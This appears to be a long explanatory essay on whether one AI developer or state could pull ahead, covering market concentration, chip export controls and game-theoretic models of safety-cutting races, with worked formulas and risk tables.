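Investors and chip makers have so far backed several developers. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each seeking a trillion-dollar valuation in their stock-market debuts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each part of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, equivalent to roughly nine and seven equal firms.

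Further up the supply chain, by contrast, markets are highly concentrated. The advanced packaging that AI chips require scores 8,100, because one firm does about 90% of it, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. A single supplier that sells to everyone helps keep its customers close together, but a government with power over that supplier can cut some of them off. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which traced relationships among some 9,700 organisations from public documents, points to the same risk: a few holders of scarce inputs can set the terms on which everyone else competes.

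Market shares are also weak evidence of which developers can afford to train the best model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Money and chips therefore give more reason to expect several American developers to stay level with each other than to expect Chinese developers to catch up.

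Customers help the followers by switching to cheaper models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports on a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models each built a website for the same fictional coffee business. Most of the sites worked fully, but the cost ranged from $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max to $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI spending from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Arbel and Tokson argue that little stops customers from switching, because an AI model, unlike a social network, doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it.

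Polsia's founder would still choose Anthropic if cost didn't matter. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Leading developers can also compete on price. OpenAI's budget model, for example, built the coffee site for $4.35. Customers who switch therefore keep the developers of cheaper models in business, but may not bring them enough money to reach the frontier.

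### States that want their own AI

A government may pay for a developer that the market wouldn't support, because relying on a rival's AI would give that rival power over it. Akimitsu traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country can turn lopsided trade into political power. Stanford's 2026 index added a framework for "AI sovereignty", according to commentary from Fudan University, covering a country's own infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. In China, Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems that use its processors, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

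China wants independence but still lacks advanced chips, and Qian disputes several common claims that it will soon catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones. Its supposed data advantage is also doubtful, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and developers in both countries train largely on the same internet. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

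Fear of depending on a rival's AI can also push a government to seek dominance, because it may decide that its country is safe only if nobody can challenge it. This fear therefore makes it more likely that several states will compete, but not that they will accept sharing power.

### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think that the word "race" misleads American policymakers. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they expect the United States and China to keep adding AI capabilities indefinitely, with no such endpoint. Because knowledge leaks, a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. The only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other side, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They argue that politicians who mean that should say so openly.

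They concede that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and hired researchers. They think self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if growth were exponential, which they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent. With slower growth, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

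The argument is convincing about commerce, where a company that falls a few months behind can recover, but less convincing about military power. A temporary technical advantage would be enough if it let the leader disable its rivals, and someone might still try this even though it would be monstrous. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. Their better reply is that many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so even a far superior AI might fail to disarm the country.

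They also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each country's spending looks like a threat to the other. Qian found a version of this in Washington, where several people wanted a bigger lead over China so that America could slow down without falling behind, but nobody could say how big the lead would have to be.

### What could let one developer pull away

Restrictions on chips are already having some effect. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot depends heavily on such centres. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major releases, usually six months, could stretch to 12 or more if it lost all access to them. The frontier is rising by 14 index points a year, so six extra months would put Moonshot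 about 7 points further behind, nearly as much as the gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

That is the worst case, because the department will consider applications one by one, Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, and developers that already train partly on Chinese chips are less exposed. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years. It is less sure about the period after that, because China may catch up in making chips. In any case, export controls can widen the gap between American and Chinese developers without widening the gaps among American developers.

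AI-assisted research could widen the capability gap between developers. A developer with more computing power can run more copies of its best AI on its own research, so Epoch AI thinks this could happen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. METR found that Anthropic has doubled its pace, so the concern is not purely theoretical, although nobody has published a comparable assessment of its rivals.

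A merger or nationalisation would reduce the number of leading developers faster than any technical advance. Artificial Analysis saw no consolidation among developers in 2025. But if the American government combined the leading American companies into one project, the nearest competitor would be Chinese, and the lead would grow from weeks or a few months to perhaps six or seven months, even before the project had improved its AI.

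### Several at arrival, several afterwards

Most of these reasons concern who will still be competing when transformative AI arrives, and some become weaker once it does. A cheaper supplier does not protect against a leader that can disable an army, and a leak that takes four months may come too late if the decisive period lasts three. Nuclear weapons and states' determination to stay independent probably remain the strongest reasons after that point.

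Arbel and Tokson expect continuing competition with no settled winner, but they give no probability for it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, tracks a narrower prediction that Chinese models will lead public leaderboards. As of its last update, no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall ranking. Neither forecast gives the probability that one power will end up ruling the others.

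The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives odds. It uses "unipolar" much as Bostrom does, but counts an outcome as multipolar only if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of the century. Its author sees about a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 and expects a stable outcome soon afterward, or even before.

| Outcome sought by the leading project | Chance it is sought | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if sought | Chance of both |
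|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (about 17%) |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) |

The remaining 58% is the chance of existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. The author thinks an attempt at dominance is twice as likely as an attempt at a settlement, but much more dangerous, because it leaves little time for safety work and could provoke sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. If catastrophe is avoided, these estimates imply a 60% chance of a multipolar outcome.

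The fractions are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If attempts at dominance avoided catastrophe more than three-eighths of the time, instead of the assumed quarter, the unipolar outcome would become more likely than the multipolar one. The table also has no row for failed attempts, such as when a state tries to dominate the others, gets caught, and ends up sharing power with them. The post describes such a case among its multipolar stories, but its calculation counts every attempt at dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success.

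## The standard model of a race with one winner

If several developers are within months of each other, each has to decide how much safety work it can do without falling too far behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out what developers would choose if only the first to finish could win. The short paper began as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and later appeared in the journal *AI & Society* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Later models of AI races often start from it, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it foundational in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

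The model resembles the two-speed game between A and B, but it allows any number of developers, any level of safety, and differences in ability. It also shows how the danger depends on what developers know about each other.

### The rules

Each of n developers has a capability c, which covers everything that helps it finish early, such as talent and money. Capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each developer chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI.

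The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

- 1 for the winner if its AI works
- 1 − e for every loser if the winner's AI works
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a developer doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the developer as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a developer regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

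Suppose A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.6. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins with a score of 0.4 to B's 0.1, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. B could win by cutting its safety to 0.1, which would raise its score to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 90%, giving B an expected payoff of 0.1. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing when A wins, so B gains by cutting safety. If enmity is 0.5, B expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from letting A win, so it does better by keeping its safety at 0.5.

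Total safety lowers a developer's score by one point, so μ shows how much differences in capability matter relative to that loss. At μ = 1, a totally safe developer with the highest possible capability would only tie with a developer that has no capability and takes no precautions. At μ = 4, it would beat any rival that takes no precautions and has a capability below 3. As μ approaches 0, capability hardly matters and developers take no precautions.

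### When nobody knows any capability

In the first case, developers know the rules and the value of μ but not anyone's capability, including their own. They all face the same decision, so the natural equilibrium is a shared safety level s that no developer wants to depart from if the others keep to it. Each developer then wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one developer lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This turns a loss into a win if its capability is less than ε below its best rival's. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Its expected payoff is then s from winning instead of (1 − e)s from losing, a gain of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

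The cut also makes the developer's AI more dangerous in the races the developer would have won anyway. These occur with probability 1/n, and the developer loses ε in each, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, developers choose total safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With e = 1 and μ = 1, two developers each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five developers each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If everyone were totally safe, each developer's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 with two developers and from 0.04 to 0.2 with five.

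The number of developers affects this result only by changing the downside of cutting safety. A developer with more rivals wins less often, so its recklessness is less likely to matter, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

Safety doesn't fall to zero, because an unsafe victory isn't worth much. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that a developer with no precautions would be competing for a world that is about to become worthless. In the equation, the gain from a cut in safety shrinks as s falls, but the loss stays the same. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1, the gain is twice the loss at total safety, and the two are equal at s = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach that point gradually, with each trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others.

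### When developers know only their own capability

Under private information, each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker developers take bigger risks. A weak developer rarely wins, because all its rivals must be even weaker, so it loses little by making those wins more dangerous. A small cut in safety also raises its chance of winning by a large proportion.

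With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1, this safety level is x/2. A developer with the maximum capability of 1 chooses 0.5, the same level every developer chose when they knew nothing about capabilities. A developer with a capability of 0.4 chooses only 0.2. Learning their own capability therefore leads every developer below the maximum to choose a lower safety level.

Strong developers don't compensate for this by being extra careful, because the race has become tighter. They use part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. In this example, capabilities range from 0 to 1 but scores only from 0 to 0.5, so cutting safety by a given amount is twice as likely to move a developer ahead of a rival.

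The most capable developer still wins. With two developers, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%. With five developers, safety is x/5 and the winner's capability averages 5/6, so its safety averages 1/6 and the risk is 83%.

For other values, let K = en − e + 1, the capability at which a developer chooses total safety. The risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and K^n/((n + 1)μ^n) if μ is above K.

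### When everyone knows every capability

Under public information, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the two most capable developers, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − Δ to overtake. It then expects slightly less than s − Δ from overtaking and (1 − e)s from letting the leader win, so it gains from overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or chooses total safety if the gap is at least as large as e.

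For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by choosing a level below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it, while losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth more than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake.

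The runner-up also has to be reckless enough to keep the leader under pressure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) treat this model as a special case of a more general one in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and show that the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. At full enmity (e = 1), the runner-up takes no precautions at all. Because the runner-up never builds its AI, its recklessness causes harm only by making the leader less safe.

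With n developers, the gap between the top two averages μ/(n + 1). At full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the average gap is 1/3 with two developers and 1/6 with five, so the risks are 67% and 83%, the same as under private information. The risks match only at full enmity and when μ is at most 1. If μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). If μ is above e, the risk also includes the term (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n), because the leader's safety can't exceed its maximum.

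The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Developers | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
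| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.27 |

### Is it dangerous to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger increases as developers know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when no developer knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that developers in this position are reluctant to cut corners because they can't tell whether it would help or hurt them.

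Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and since the most capable developer wins, every other developer must be weak too. Under public information, the winner is reckless if the top two developers are close in capability, which is much more likely than every developer being weak when μ is large. With two developers and full enmity, doubling μ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk to a quarter under private information (from 8.3% to 2.1%) but only roughly halves it under public information (from 23% to 12%).

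But the abstract overstates the result. With an enmity of 0.5, μ = 1 and two developers, the risk is 56% under private information and 42% under public information. At this enmity, a loser keeps half the value of winning, so a runner-up that knows it is well behind would rather let the leader finish safely, and the leader can be safer because it knows this. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in their discussion. They suggest encouraging developers to share information when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher, though they note that secrecy can hinder trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the comparison between private and public information also depends on how much luck affects who wins.

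The finding that ignorance is safest may now have little practical use. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. By 2026, the leading developers were releasing models every few months and outsiders were ranking them. Some information stays private because developers also have unreleased models, but they now know far more than the no-information case assumes.

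Learning about its own progress could also make a developer more careful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argues that a lab might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed that their current or upcoming work could threaten humanity's survival. The model can't capture this effect, because the developers in it know from the start exactly how dangerous each safety level is.

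### When an extra developer makes the race safer

When developers know nothing or know everything, adding more of them either raises the risk or leaves it at zero. With private information, adding developers can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two developers to five raises it from 56% to 72% when μ = 1 but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% when μ = 4.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks under private information, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more developers. This is right for large values of μ but doesn't quite account for the figures at μ = 4, because having more rivals also changes which developers take risks. A developer cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two developers, and below 3 when there are five. The chance that the winner cuts corners rises from 14% to 24%. The overall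 risk still falls because a winner that cuts corners does so less severely, with an average chance of disaster of 17% instead of 33%.

The reversal is also of limited use. At this level of enmity, five developers are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two is already about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to merge. They think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new developers somehow didn't know each other's capabilities. Other models give different reasons to worry about the number of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

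### What a loser keeps

Enmity, e, measures how much worse it is to lose to a safe rival than to win, not how much the developers hate each other. The 90 to 10 split in the earlier game between A and B corresponds to an enmity of about 0.89, because the loser gets a ninth of what the winner gets. At e = 0.5, the loser gets half as much as the winner. A low e therefore describes a partly shared outcome, even though only one developer finishes first.

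Sharing greatly reduces the risk. Under public information with two developers and μ = 1, the risk falls from 67% at full enmity (e = 1) to 42% at e = 0.5 and 19% at e = 0.2. When no developer knows its own or its rivals' capability, two developers choose total safety if losing is worth at least half as much as winning, while five do so only if losing is worth at least 80% as much.

Developers could lower their enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, under which the winner gives a fraction t of its gains to good causes. The parameter d measures how much less a developer values these donations than keeping the money, from 0 (equally good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity then falls from e to e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

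Suppose enmity starts at 1, the winner pledges half its gains and d is 0.4. Enmity then falls to 0.625. With two developers, μ = 1 and public information, this reduces the risk of disaster from 67% to 49%. Bova and colleagues find that developers can also gain from such a pledge, because they become more likely to survive and enjoy any prize. With two developers, μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both would do better by pledging all their gains if d were at most about 0.4. The pledge is difficult to enforce, because a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

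Enmity depends on both a developer's share of the gains and its feelings about the winner. A developer that trusted its rival to use AI well might have low enmity even if it expected no money. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest practical and political ways to lower enmity, including sharing technology, building trust between nations and agreeing on common aims.

Even so, e can't describe every kind of multipolar outcome. It stays the same whether the loser finishes a day or ten years after the winner, so a developer in the model can't increase its share by staying close behind.

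### What the model assumes

In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues present the model as a guide to making AI safer "should these results persist in more realistic models". Several of the model's simplifications make its race more of a single-winner contest than a real one might be.

The race has only one round. Each developer chooses its safety level once, so it can't see a rival speeding up, respond to an accident or make keeping a promise depend on whether a rival keeps its own. The ratchet describes how developers might reach the equilibrium, but the model calculates only the equilibrium itself. Roussel and colleagues, whose model of two states also has a single round, list this as a limitation. They expect that in a longer race a state might hold back for a while and start hurrying only when extra safety work was no longer worth the risk of being overtaken.

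In the model, only the winner's safety affects the risk. A careless developer that causes a disaster first counts as the winner, and a careless developer in second place never turns on its AI. This makes sense if the winner immediately gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to stop everyone else, but much less sense if the runner-up can release its own AI a few months later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their model, since a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence.

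In the original model, a developer also never loses more from a disaster than the prize it hoped to win. At full enmity, a disaster and a safe rival's victory are both worth 0, so a disaster makes a developer that is about to lose no worse off. Roussel and colleagues instead give a disaster a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than the gain from winning safely. Making the same change to the derivation for the no-information case gives an equilibrium safety level of μ(1 + C)/(en). With e = 1, μ = 1 and C = 1, two developers choose a safety level of 1 (total safety) instead of 0.5, and five choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. The original model may therefore exaggerate the danger from developers who strongly fear a disaster, although five of them would still have a 60% chance of causing one.

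The policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety must slow a developer down. Customers may prefer companies that behave responsibly, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If some precautions help a developer enough to offset the delay they cause, the model applies only to the rest.

The pressure to cut safety comes mostly from the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Under public information and full enmity, a leader that is 0.01 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.01, which means a 99% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival could give up all precautions and be sure of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the assumption of a certain win a strong one, because research involves luck and a developer that is slightly behind may still make the discovery first.

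## What changes when a small lead does not decide everything

When the developer with the highest score is certain to win, a tiny cut in safety can greatly increase its expected payoff. Suppose two developers have the same capability and a safety level of 0.5, so each has a 50% chance of winning. At full enmity, each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one lowers its safety to 0.499, it is certain to win and its expected payoff almost doubles, to 0.499, while the chance of disaster rises only from 50% to 50.1%.

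When a small lead decides everything, a developer's payoff jumps once it spends enough on capability to pull ahead. Real races probably have fewer such jumps. Removing them makes a race safer, but developers may still have good reasons to hurry.

### When a cut in safety pays

In 2018, a LessWrong user called rk, working largely with Nuño Sempere, analysed the cliff in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*. The post begins with two developers that have equal resources and divide them between safety and capability. Whichever puts more into capability wins. They race to the bottom because a tiny increase in the chance of disaster brings a large increase in the chance of winning, and, as rk puts it, "finite always beats infinitesimal". They do so even if each would much rather see its rival succeed than have a disaster.

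rk then removes the cliff by letting the developer that spends less on capability win some of the time. Let p be a developer's chance of winning and s the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. The rival's AI is safe with probability s₂. A disaster is worth 0 to the developer, its own safe AI is worth a, and the rival's safe AI is worth b. Its expected payoff is:

p × s × a + (1 − p) × s₂ × b

Moving a little money from safety to capability raises p by a small amount, δp, and lowers s by a small amount, δs. The developer gains δp × (sa − s₂b), because it now wins some races that its rival would have won. It loses δs × p × a, because its AI is more dangerous in the races it wins. The gain exceeds the loss if:

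(δs/s) ÷ (δp/p) < 1 − s₂b/(sa)

A developer should shift resources to capability only if the relative fall in its chance of safety, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than the relative loss it expects if its rival wins.

For example, suppose each developer has a 50% chance of winning (p) and an 80% chance of being safe (s), and values a rival's success half as much as its own. The relative loss is 0.5. A shift then raises p to 51%, a relative rise of 2%. If it lowers s to 79.6%, a relative fall of 0.5%, the ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.25. This is below the relative loss, so the developer gains from the shift. If it lowers s to 78.4%, the ratio is 1 and the developer loses.

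When both developers are equally safe, the relative loss equals enmity. At a cliff, a tiny fall in safety greatly raises the chance of winning, so the ratio of the fall to the rise is close to 0 and almost any enmity justifies the cut. Without a cliff, a developer can reach a point where further cuts would leave it worse off.

The safety of a rival's AI also matters under this rule. Suppose a developer's own AI would be safe 30% of the time and its rival's 90% of the time, and the developer still values a safe AI built by the rival half as much as one it builds itself. The developer's expected value is then 0.45 if the rival wins and 0.30 if the developer wins. It should move resources toward safety, even though this makes it more likely to lose.

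### Racing a reckless rival

A developer might instead face a rival that is likely to finish first and build something dangerous. In rk's example, the developer cares only whether the AI is safe, not who builds it. It starts with a chance p of winning and a chance q that its AI would be safe, while the chance for its rival's AI is only r × q. As the developer copies its rival's priorities, its chance of winning rises linearly to 50% and the chance that its AI would be safe falls linearly to r × q.

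rk first concluded that the developer should shift toward capability if q − p is less than one half. A commenter found an error in the algebra, and rk agreed. At the start, the relative fall in safety is 1 − r and the relative rise in the chance of winning is (½ − p)/p. The relative loss if the rival wins is also 1 − r, so this term cancels. The developer should begin shifting only if p is less than ½ − p, which means that p must be below one quarter.

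The correction can reverse the advice. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival has a 20% chance of being safe. Under the original rule, the developer should not shift, because 0.8 − 0.1 is more than one half. Under the corrected rule, it should shift, because 10% is less than 25%. If it shifts until its chance of winning is 25%, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises from 26% to about 29%. If it keeps shifting until it is as reckless as its rival, the chance falls to 20%.

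So a developer with no selfish interest in winning can still have a reason to race. How much it should race depends on how easily it can catch up and how much safety it gives up to do so. This example assumes a straight line for each, which is only a guess.

### How much a small lead is worth

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, drew a broader conclusion in a comment on rk's post. Shah had been puzzled by Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, and thought the model's assumption that any lead wins the race explained it better than they had. If a model rewards risk-taking because a small lead decides everything, anything that makes a small lead less decisive should improve safety, including ignorance about rivals.

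Shah thinks most such cliffs don't exist in reality, because developers are unsure who will win and a company that isn't first to market can probably still capture a lot of value. If that is right, letting developers know slightly more about one another probably isn't a problem. But even without a cliff, a small lead can still bring a very large reward.

Economists describe how generously with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' capabilities or efforts into their chances of winning. A common version gives a developer with capability x this chance:

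x^a ÷ (the sum of x^a for all developers)

The exponent a measures how decisive a lead is. If a is 0, every developer has the same chance of winning, and if a is 1, their chances are proportional to their capability. As a becomes very large, the most capable developer becomes almost certain to win, so even a small lead decides the race again. A developer with a 10% advantage over a single rival wins 52% of the time if a is 1, 72% if a is 10 and 99% if a is 50.

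The formula can also describe how developers divide a market. For a developer that cares only about its average payoff, a guaranteed 52% of the prize is as good as a 52% chance of all of it. A government that fears conquest would much prefer the guaranteed share, because the gamble could leave it with nothing.

In the original two-speed game between A and B, a lone fast developer took 90 of the 100 points, and both developers went fast. Suppose a lone fast developer takes only 52. If B is careful, A expects 0.95 × 52 = 49.4 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B goes fast, A expects 45 by going fast and 0.95 × 48 = 45.6 by being careful. Each developer now does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither needs a promise from the other.

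This result is easily reversed. Going fast becomes the better choice again once the lone fast developer takes more than 50/0.95 = 52.6 points. At 72 points, A would expect 68.4 by going fast against a careful rival, far more than the 50 it would expect by also being careful. If going fast gives a developer a 10% advantage in capability, caution is the better choice only when decisiveness is below about 1.1, where the points are split nearly in proportion to capability.

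A greater danger leaves more room. The table shows when caution stops paying, still assuming that going fast gives a 10% advantage:

| Risk added by each fast developer | Break-even share for a lone fast developer | Highest decisiveness at which caution pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 52.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 points | 55.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 points | 62.5 | 5.4 |
| 40 points | 83.3 | 16.9 |

Dividing the prize therefore weakens the race, but ends it only if the shares are close enough to equal, given the danger. Developers act on the danger they believe in. A developer that thinks going fast adds 1 percentage point of risk would do it for any share above 50.5 percent, even if the added risk were really 40 points.

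### Steady rewards for slightly better AI

Another commenter on rk's post objected that the worst incentives come from rewards along the way, not from a final prize. A company can't build a team of a hundred researchers without showing its investors something profitable. The commenter suggested modelling AI development as a game with hundreds of rounds, in which each developer receives money and power in proportion to its total investment in capability. rk agreed that this case was important and replied that it might make a fast takeoff safer if developers knew the takeoff was coming.

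Other researchers have modeled both kinds of reward. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the fastest developer takes a benefit in every round and a much larger prize at the end, and developers share only if they tie. This puts a small cliff in every round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead divides each round's benefit in proportion to speed, so an unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one takes 60%. A proportional split has no cliff, but 60% is still more than enough to make speed the better choice in the game between A and B when the added risk is 5 points.

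Small advantages can also compound. Suppose a developer that cuts corners earns slightly more, reinvests the extra money, and grows 10% more than its rival in each round. After one round, a proportional split gives it 52% of the market. After ten rounds it is 2.6 times as capable as its rival and takes 72%, and after fifty rounds it takes 99%. A single contest with a 10% lead produces the same shares when decisiveness is 1, 10 and 50. A series of modest, proportional rewards can therefore lead to a nearly winner-takes-all outcome, unless the follower can keep copying the leader.

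This is probably the best reply to Shah. Leading AI companies depend on customers and investors long before anyone builds transformative AI, so these rewards already influence them. Copying limits the compounding, but it doesn't remove the incentive to release a better model soon.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the two kinds of reward interact when each of two countries chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people in most or all economically or militarily relevant thinking) gets a reward A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the added danger.

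Against a rival that develops normally, accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 90, B is 10 and x is 0.1. The left side is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the countries race unless the shared cost is at least 32. If they divide the prize 60 to 40 instead, the left side falls to 8. If they keep the 90 to 10 split but x rises to 0.45, because speed hardly affects who wins, the left side falls to 4. Either a more equal split or a less predictable winner can therefore reduce the incentive to race, even without the other.

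If c is larger than the left side, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other is careful. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to slow down, because one country's acceleration is enough to impose the full cost on both. Sharing the prize makes restraint possible in this model, but each country still has to trust the other to hold back.

In a longer version, the countries might reach artificial general intelligence in any round, and they earn interim returns until they do. Suppose the left side is 4 and c is 10, so accelerating loses a country 6 at the finish. If the countries expect nine rounds of interim returns first, an extra 0.67 a round from accelerating is enough to cancel that loss, compared with an extra 6 if they expect only one round. Interim returns therefore matter most when the finish is far away, which fits rk's suggestion about fast takeoffs.

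### Luck and knowledge of rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their race between two states, a state that leads by g in score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mg)), where m is decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. This function depends on the difference between the scores, while the earlier one depends on their ratio.

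Luck matters most when two states are close. In the single-winner model, two states that know they are exactly equal take no precautions at full enmity. When luck also affects who wins, a state that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by only εm/4. Each extra win is worth s, so the state gains εms/4. It loses ε/2, because the half of races it would already have won are each worth ε less. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/m, so the states choose a safety level of 0.04 if m is 50, 0.2 if m is 10 and 0.4 if m is 5. If m is 2 or less, they choose total safety.

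The same happens, less dramatically, when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the risk of disaster is 50% in the single-winner model. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives 42% if m is 10, 31% if m is 5 and no risk if m is below about 2.4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, unless risk is zero, it rises with decisiveness both in this case and when states know only their own capability. When states know each other's capabilities, the proof covers only the two extremes, showing that a perfectly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided by luck alone. In their simulations where states have this knowledge, risk climbs steeply with decisiveness, then dips slightly once m passes about 20.

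Decisiveness (m) also changes whether it is more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the main example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

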